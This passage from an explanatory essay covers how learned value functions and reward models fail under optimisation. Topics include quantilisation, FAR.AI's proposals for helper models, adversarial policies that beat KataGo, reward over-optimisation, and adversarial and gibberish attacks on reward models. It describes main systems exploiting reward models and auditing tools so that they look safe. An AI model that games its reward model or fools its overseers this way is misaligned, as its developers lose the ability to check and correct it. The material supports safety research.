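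The usual objection is that generating a face differs from maximising a score for "faceness". A generator samples from a learned distribution and only has to be right about typical faces, while a value function being maximised has to be right about whatever gets the highest score.

A planner could avoid maximisation by sampling from a learned distribution of realistic plans, the way image generators produce images. Plain sampling has no step that favours overrated plans. But the sampled plans will be about as good as those in the training data, and people usually want a planner to do better.

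A planner could sample only plans that lead to good outcomes. If a learned value function decides which outcomes are good, this is the same as keeping only options that score over a threshold, as in the table above. The value function's errors then affect the result again, and a higher threshold makes them worse if they are heavy-tailed or concentrated among bad plans. Sampling therefore helps to the extent that the learned distribution, rather than the score, determines the result.

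### Correct labels for strange inputs

Adversarial training, borrowed from image classification, is the obvious remedy. Developers would let the planner find plans that the value function overrates, label those plans correctly and retrain the function on them.

In a comment on *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Wei Dai objected that adversarial training needs two things that image researchers take for granted. The first is a model of what the attacker may do, but a superintelligent planner might be able to do almost anything. The second is a correct label for every attacked input. Image researchers get these labels by assuming that small changes preserve the label, but no such rule holds for plans, since changing a single digit in a drug dose can turn a good treatment plan into a lethal one.

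Another commenter doubted that the true categories are always simple enough for a robust classifier. For example, whether a business plan succeeds may depend so closely on its details that tiny changes reverse the outcome. Davis answered that a true function from plans to profits still exists, and that standard methods may approximate it well on normal plans and badly on artificial ones. Both could be right, and either way a developer can't label a plan by copying the label of a similar one.

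Asking people to judge each strange plan would be slow and expensive. Wei Dai added that human judgement may have adversarial examples of its own, as the perception experiments suggest. A plan that misleads the value function might also mislead the person correcting it, who would then teach the network the wrong answer. Adversarial training can still fix mistakes that people recognise, but it offers much less protection against plans they cannot judge.

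### Limiting the search

Developers can also leave the errors in place and make the planner search less hard. One method, quantilisation, starts from a base distribution of plans, such as a model of what people would do. It then picks at random from the top 1% of those plans by score, instead of taking the highest-scoring one.

This can make any given plan at most 100 times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If one base plan in a million is catastrophic, the chance of choosing a catastrophic plan is at most one in 10,000, however badly the value function overrates those plans. Similarly, picking the best of N samples makes any given plan at most N times as likely. A KL penalty sets no such limit. In the first heavy-tailed example, the model made its highest-reward answers 20 million times as likely with a KL divergence of only 0.16.

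The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. If the base consists of random sequences of actions, its top 1% may contain little that is useful or safe. A model of human behaviour is a better base if it stays accurate in situations people haven't faced. The limit must also apply to the whole plan. If an agent picks from the top 1% separately at each of ten steps, some sequences can become up to 100¹⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution.

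The limit on how often bad plans are picked also applies to good ones. If only one plan in a billion would solve a hard problem, picking at random from the top 1% finds it at most once in ten million tries. Developers who want exceptional results will be tempted to pick from a smaller top fraction, but shrinking that fraction weakens the guarantee against bad plans by the same factor.

### Building systems around helpers that can fail

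*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, argues for planning on the assumption that robustness will remain unsolved. It focuses mainly on helper models, which developers use to train or check a more powerful main system. Examples include reward models and tools that inspect a network for hidden goals. If the main system can exploit its helpers, it may appear safe by their measures without being safe.

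In 2023, FAR.AI's subjective guess was a 20% chance that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that they would do so afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never would. "Solved" meant only that nobody could exploit a system to cause a catastrophe in practice. The case for preparing for failure doesn't depend on the exact figures.

The risk varies with the helper's role. FAR.AI rated it high when training directly maximises the helper's score, as with a reward model. It rated the risk low to medium for imitation learning, where the main system only has to match human demonstrations, and for auditing tools, which the main system isn't trained to satisfy.

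Several of FAR.AI's proposals follow from this:

- Keep auditing tools separate from training, and don't let the main system query them.
- Use several helpers that work in different ways, so that at least one may raise the alarm.
- Start from imitation of people, and add only as much optimisation as necessary.
- Periodically return the main system to an earlier version and retrain it with the latest overseer, the helper that scores its behaviour.

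With these resets, an overseer can recover from being fooled once, as long as the same trick doesn't keep working. If the retrained system behaves very differently from its predecessor, the predecessor may have been exploiting a flaw.

None of this makes vulnerable helpers safe to rely on completely. Adversarial examples often transfer between models, so different helpers may fail together. Separation is also hard to maintain, because a company that has spent heavily on a system is unlikely to discard it after one failed audit. It will probably adjust the training and try again, and repeated attempts select for systems that pass the audit, whether or not they are safe. Resets don't help with a trick that neither the overseer nor the people supervising it notice.

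FAR.AI also points out that many exploits would be tolerable. In its example, a self-driving car's reward model gives 1 point for reaching the destination, 3 for circling the block when it sees certain stickers, and −10 for crashing. An attacker with stickers could make the car waste its passengers' time, but crashing would still score far lower than the other outcomes. Designers who can't remove every error might therefore concentrate on the few that could lead to disaster, though they would first have to identify them.

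## Experiments on Go programs and reward models

Go programs and reward models let researchers test the last section's argument on working systems. Go is a demanding case because the best programs play far better than any person. The rules determine the winner, so the value function's errors are easy to recognise once the game is over.

### How KataGo chooses a move

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

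KataGo was the strongest open-source Go program when these experiments began. Its neural network has two main outputs. The policy gives a probability for each possible next move, and the value estimates the chance of winning from the current position. KataGo combines them through Monte Carlo tree search:

1. Start at the current position and follow moves that the search has already explored, favouring those with good estimates and those the policy recommends, until reaching a new position.
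2. Estimate the value of the new position with the network.
3. Use that value to update the estimates for every move on the path.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out, then play the move with the best support.

Each repetition of the search is called a visit, and the number of visits per move measures how much the program searches. KataGo learns by playing against itself. Its policy learns to predict the moves the search selects, and its value estimate learns to predict the winner. Without search, the network plays about as well as one of Europe's top 100 players. With 4,096 visits per move, it is much stronger than the best human players.

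Search corrects many of the network's mistakes, because a bad move often leads to positions that are obviously bad. It helps much less when the network misjudges the later positions in the same way.

### Training an opponent against a frozen copy

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat KataGo. The program played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's policy to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position, but they did not use its parameters or gradients.

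Wang and colleagues started the attacker against an early, weak version of KataGo, because an attacker that always loses learns slowly. They moved it to stronger versions as its win rate rose, then gradually increased the amount of search KataGo used.

A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first attacker tricked KataGo into passing while the attacker was ahead under the computer rules KataGo was using. The attacker trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers blocked this trick with a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 test games.

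They repeated the training against the patched program, and the new attacker found a different weakness. It also beat KataGo without the patch, using 600 visits per move itself:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At ten million visits, a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

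The attacker is a poor Go player, and amateurs beat it. It wins only by leading KataGo into a particular kind of mistake.

### The cyclic-group error

The attacker lets KataGo build a closed ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and fills its liberties. A person can easily see that KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, but KataGo plays elsewhere until the attacker captures the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, then collapses, often one move before the capture.

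People can copy the attack. One member of the team, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage that a human professional would almost never lose with. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits per move. The trained attacker, which had trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against a third program, ELF OpenGo.

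In a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, an online discussion of the attack, KataGo's developer suggested that the network may estimate a group's liberties by passing counts from stone to stone. This shortcut would work in more than 99.9% of cases, so training would put little pressure on the network to learn a more complicated method. In a ring of stones, the counts could travel all the way round and include the same liberties twice. The developer was more than 70% confident in the general explanation, a local shortcut combined with a shortage of training examples.

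Measurements inside the network are compatible with this. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a closed ring and one without. The network's activity was similar up to layer 25, but a few channels in layer 26 differed sharply. Training on cyclic positions changed those channels' activity in much the same way as breaking the ring did. These results locate part of the error but do not show how the network counts liberties.

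### Three defences

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to remove the weakness and trained new attackers against each defended network. The table gives the attackers' win rates at different amounts of search by the defended program. It lists each attacker's training compute as a share of the compute used to train the defended network, including the compute used to train any earlier attacker it started from.

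| Defended network | Attacker | Attacker's compute | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built positions, December 2023 | New "gift" attack | 6% | 91% | – | – |
| Hand-built positions, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 13% | – | 65% | 27% |
| Hand-built positions, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | 9% | – | 75% | 56% |
| Nine training rounds | Attacker from the ninth round | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
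| Nine training rounds | New cyclic, early starting point | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
| Nine training rounds | New cyclic, later starting point | 9% | 91% | – | – |
| Vision transformer | Original cyclic | 393% | 2.5% | – | – |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 467% | – | – | 78% |

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-built positions with a cyclic attack under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original attacker had lost all 50 games against a new network that used only 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games against that network at 4,096 visits.

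Tseng and colleagues beat KataGo's December 2023 network with another cyclic attack and a new "gift" attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones as if it could capture one back. A rule against repeating earlier board positions forbids the recapture. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives information about which moves the rule forbids. After the developers added examples of both attacks to KataGo's training, the cyclic attacker's win rate fell from 65% to 3% against the May 2024 network, and the gift attacker's fell from 91% to zero. Another cyclic attacker, using a larger ring, then won 75% of games.

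Tseng and colleagues next trained KataGo and the attacker in repeated rounds. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker until its win rate stopped improving, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its general strength. After nine rounds, it beat all the attackers from earlier rounds, but the ninth attacker still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

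They also trained two attackers that had never played against the intermediate versions of KataGo. Both found cyclic attacks that worked at 512 visits. To a person, the attacks from different rounds look like small variations on one idea, differing mainly in the size and position of the ring and the stones inside it. The network learned to handle each variation without learning the general rule. The training also seems to have weakened KataGo's ordinary play somewhat, because the undefended network it started from won 66% of their games at equal search.

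Each layer of KataGo's convolutional network combines information from neighbouring points. A vision transformer can combine information from across the whole board in one layer, so it might not need a local shortcut. Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer from scratch through self-play, and they estimate that it reached the level of the top human players at 32,768 visits. Without retraining, the original attacker beat the transformer at 512 visits in 2.5% of games. A retrained attacker beat it at 65,536 visits in 78% of games.

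Convolution therefore can't be the whole explanation. However, this attack needed much more compute relative to its victim's training than the others did. The transformer had only 563 GPU-days of training, and adapting the existing attacker took about 410 GPU-days, nearly three quarters as much. A larger transformer with more training might be harder to beat.

These results are stronger evidence against the defences than against the possibility of a robust Go program. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attacker took little compute. In the repeated rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training the defender. They suggest that a faster way to generate varied attacks could make adversarial training work. They also suggest that training against a varied population of opponents might uncover such weaknesses without a dedicated attacker.

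### How far more search helps

When the defending program searched more, every attacker tested at several search budgets won less often, but the size of the drop varied widely. Increasing the original KataGo's search about 2,400-fold, from 4,096 to ten million visits, reduced the attacker's win rate only from 97% to 72%. An eightfold increase for the nine-round network reduced one attacker's win rate from 81% to 4%.

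The gift attack also weakened quickly with search. Its damage appears within two or three moves, which is probably why looking ahead exposes it. A cyclic attack develops over much longer sequences, and the value network may keep misjudging the positions along the way. If it does, the search returns the same wrong estimate from many branches.

To judge whether the improvement was large, Tseng and colleagues measured how much extra search each network needed to beat a copy of itself. The defended networks needed even more to beat the most effective attackers, although those attackers were otherwise weak players.

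### Newer networks

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, built a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. They trained it and a convolutional network with the same number of blocks on a million games between strong human players. Both networks then played the original cyclic attacker from 24 openings that already contained a ring, 30 times each. The attacker won 70.4% of games against the convolutional network and 23.9% against the mixed one.

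The mixed network is clearly better at recognising these rings. Its average squared error in predicting who would own each point of the board fell from 2.58 to 1.07. But nobody trained an attacker specifically against it. The original attacker did even worse against the pure transformer, winning 2.5% of games, before retraining raised its win rate to 78%. The two tests used different networks, openings and amounts of search, so the mixed network might hold up better against a retrained attacker, but its result against the original one doesn't establish that.

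KataGo's developers have since released transformer networks of their own. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports much stronger analysis at about the same speed, with fewer misreadings of complicated fights. Better ordinary play doesn't establish that the new networks resist adversarial attacks, since KataGo was already far stronger than people when it lost to the ring attack. Measuring their robustness would require training new attackers against them.

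### Over-optimising a reward model

A reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the one that people preferred. The usual training loss for a pair is

−ln σ(R(preferred) − R(rejected)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

R is the score, and σ converts the difference between two scores into a probability. If one answer scores 2 points higher than another, the model predicts an 88% chance that people prefer it.

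In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied what happens when optimisation against such a score goes too far. Asking people to judge every answer would have been expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models on data labelled by the gold model, then optimised answers for a proxy's score and tracked the gold score. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first, levelled off and then fell.

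Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. When the researchers picked the best of N sampled answers, the gain in gold score closely followed

d × (α − βd),

and with reinforcement learning it followed d × (α − β ln d), where α and β are fitted constants. If α were 1 and β were 0.1, the first curve would peak at d = 5 and return to zero at d = 10. Under the optimiser's curse with independent, normally distributed errors, true value would have kept rising. The fall suggests that the proxies' errors had heavier tails or were concentrated among poor answers.

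### Training attackers to improve reward models

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained language models to find a reward model's mistakes, then used the mistakes as training data. An attacker needs some sign that a high-scoring answer is actually bad, and they used a second reward model for this. The attacker's reward was

R₁ − λR₂,

where R₁ is the score from the model under attack, R₂ is the score from the second model, and λ is between 8 and 12. It received this reward only if R₁ was above the average for ordinary answers to the same prompt, and a lower one otherwise. The attacker therefore looked for answers that the first model rated as better than average and the second rated as terrible.

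Researchers attacked three leading reward models. An attack counted as a success if the reward model preferred the attacker's answer to another one and a judge disagreed. Four people judged 50 pairs for each method, and two language models judged a larger set.

| Reward model | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B | Ordinary over-optimisation, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
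| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

The last column shows results for a model trained only to get high scores, for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. This model produced successful attacks much less often than the dedicated attacker. In a separate test with a gold reward model, many over-optimised answers were still good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting.

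Each reward model had its own weaknesses. One gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. The attacks transferred weakly or not at all between models. The low figure for Llama 405B on the second reward model may mean that the same answers also fooled the judge.

To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues paired each adversarial answer with a good ordinary answer and labelled the ordinary one as preferred. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, retrained the reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked.

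Chatbots trained with the repaired reward model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as those trained with an ordinary one. In the test with a gold reward model, the best gold score rose only slightly, so the main gain was stability. The repaired model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, was 84.0%, barely above the ordinary model's 83.3%. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours, three times the 224 needed for standard training.

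Adding many more than 1,000 adversarial pairs lowered performance, possibly because the attacks were too similar to one another. The method also misses any bad answer that both reward models rate highly.

The evidence that the repaired reward models withstand attack comes from the same attack method that supplied their training data. In Go, networks that beat every earlier attacker still lost to new ones, so passing this kind of test didn't reliably indicate robustness. The longer period of stable chatbot training is better evidence because it reflects what developers need from the reward model and doesn't depend on that attack method.

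### Gibberish with a top score

The attackers in that study wrote mostly readable text. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, deliberately searched outside ordinary language. A language model wrote an answer, a fixed substitution replaced its tokens (words and pieces of words) with different ones, and the reward model scored the resulting text. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the language model to raise the score. The attacker had no access to the reward model's parameters or gradients.

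The main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. The researchers tested two substitutions on 100 prompts, with eight answers per prompt, and compared the scores with those of GPT-5's answers.

| Text | Average score | Share scoring above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| GPT-5 answers | 17.48 | – |
| Trained gibberish, first substitution | 33.64 | 97.6% |
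| Trained gibberish, second substitution | 43.78 | 100% |

When a prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, GPT-5's story scored 30.63, while the attacker's jumble of programming terms, punctuation and fragments of several languages scored 43.75. The average gap across prompts was 26.3 points. If the training formula held for scores this far apart, that gap would mean odds of more than 200 billion to one that people prefer the gibberish.

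Strange text alone does not get a high score. Random tokens scored below zero, and the untrained attacker averaged −18.15 with the second substitution. The attack succeeded because of the search, as it did on the concentric spheres.

The high scores can also depend on the whole text. With the first substitution, the score stayed below GPT-5's average when the researchers cut the answers to 1,792 tokens or fewer. It jumped from about 7 to over 30 when they included the last 256 tokens, so the reward model was not just adding a small bonus for each odd fragment.

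A second reward model, built on Qwen instead of Llama, had the same weakness. GPT-5's answers scored 8.12 on average, while the two kinds of gibberish averaged 16.86 and 14.81. The gibberish outscored GPT-5's answer 97.9% and 92.9% of the time, respectively.

These results show that both reward models have extreme errors, and that an attacker who sees only scores can find them. They are much weaker evidence that ordinary chatbot training would end in gibberish, because Zhang and colleagues switched off the usual KL penalty and the substitution started their search among meaningless texts. A chatbot in ordinary training starts from fluent answers and would have to pass through many intermediate ones to reach gibberish.

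As a rough calculation, suppose the original chatbot would give each of the 2,048 tokens in a gibberish answer a probability of 1 in 1,000. A model that always produced that answer would have a KL divergence of about 14,000 from the original, so a penalty of 0.002 points per unit would cancel the 26-point gain. The real divergence could be much smaller, because the gibberish was very repetitive and language models predict repetitive text better as it goes on. Running the attack with the usual penalty would show how much the penalty matters for these models.

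Both reward models also belong to the same product family, and the researchers tested no defences. A filter that rejects text no fluent writer would produce might stop most of this gibberish, but it would do little against an answer that repeats the prompt or omits punctuation.

### Comparing the searches

| Case | What searches | What it can change | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image attack | An attacker's algorithm | Pixel values | The perturbation budget |
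| Attack on KataGo | An opponent in training | Its own moves | The rules of Go and KataGo's replies |
| Ordinary chatbot training | The chatbot's own training | Its answers | Usually a KL penalty |
| Bukharin and colleagues | A separate attacking model | Its answers | A minimum score from the target |
| Zhang and colleagues | A separate attacking model | Text after substitution | A maximum length |

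Chatbot training is the most similar to the planner of the last section, because the system that the reward model is supposed to guide does the searching. In Go, KataGo's search chose the losing moves, but an opponent had to steer the game towards a cyclic group, a ring of stones that rarely forms when KataGo plays itself. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, none of them had exploited the weakness before a trained attacker revealed it.

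Dedicated attackers also find more reward model errors than ordinary over-optimisation does. Under human judgement, they succeeded against the three reward models 79% to 100% of the time, compared with 18% to 24% for ordinary over-optimisation. Results from dedicated attackers therefore show what a reward model could get wrong under deliberate attack, but may greatly overstate what a normal training run will exploit.

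The Go and reward-model attacks do not depend on keeping perturbations small. The attacker has no original input to stay close to, and a small change may alter the right answer. In the two positions that differed by one stone, for example, that stone decided whether the ring was closed. The theorem about distances on a sphere gives no estimate of how soon a game will reach a misjudged position or how many words separate a good answer from an overrated one.

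A defender also can't copy labels from nearby inputs. Go doesn't require that, because playing a game to the end reveals the winner. Adversarial training still left KataGo open to new versions of the same attack, because the training didn't cover enough of the variations. Reward models face both problems, unreliable labels and incomplete coverage. Bukharin and colleagues labelled their adversarial answers automatically, assuming that an answer is bad if the second reward model gives it a very low score, and there is no equivalent of a finished game to check that assumption against.
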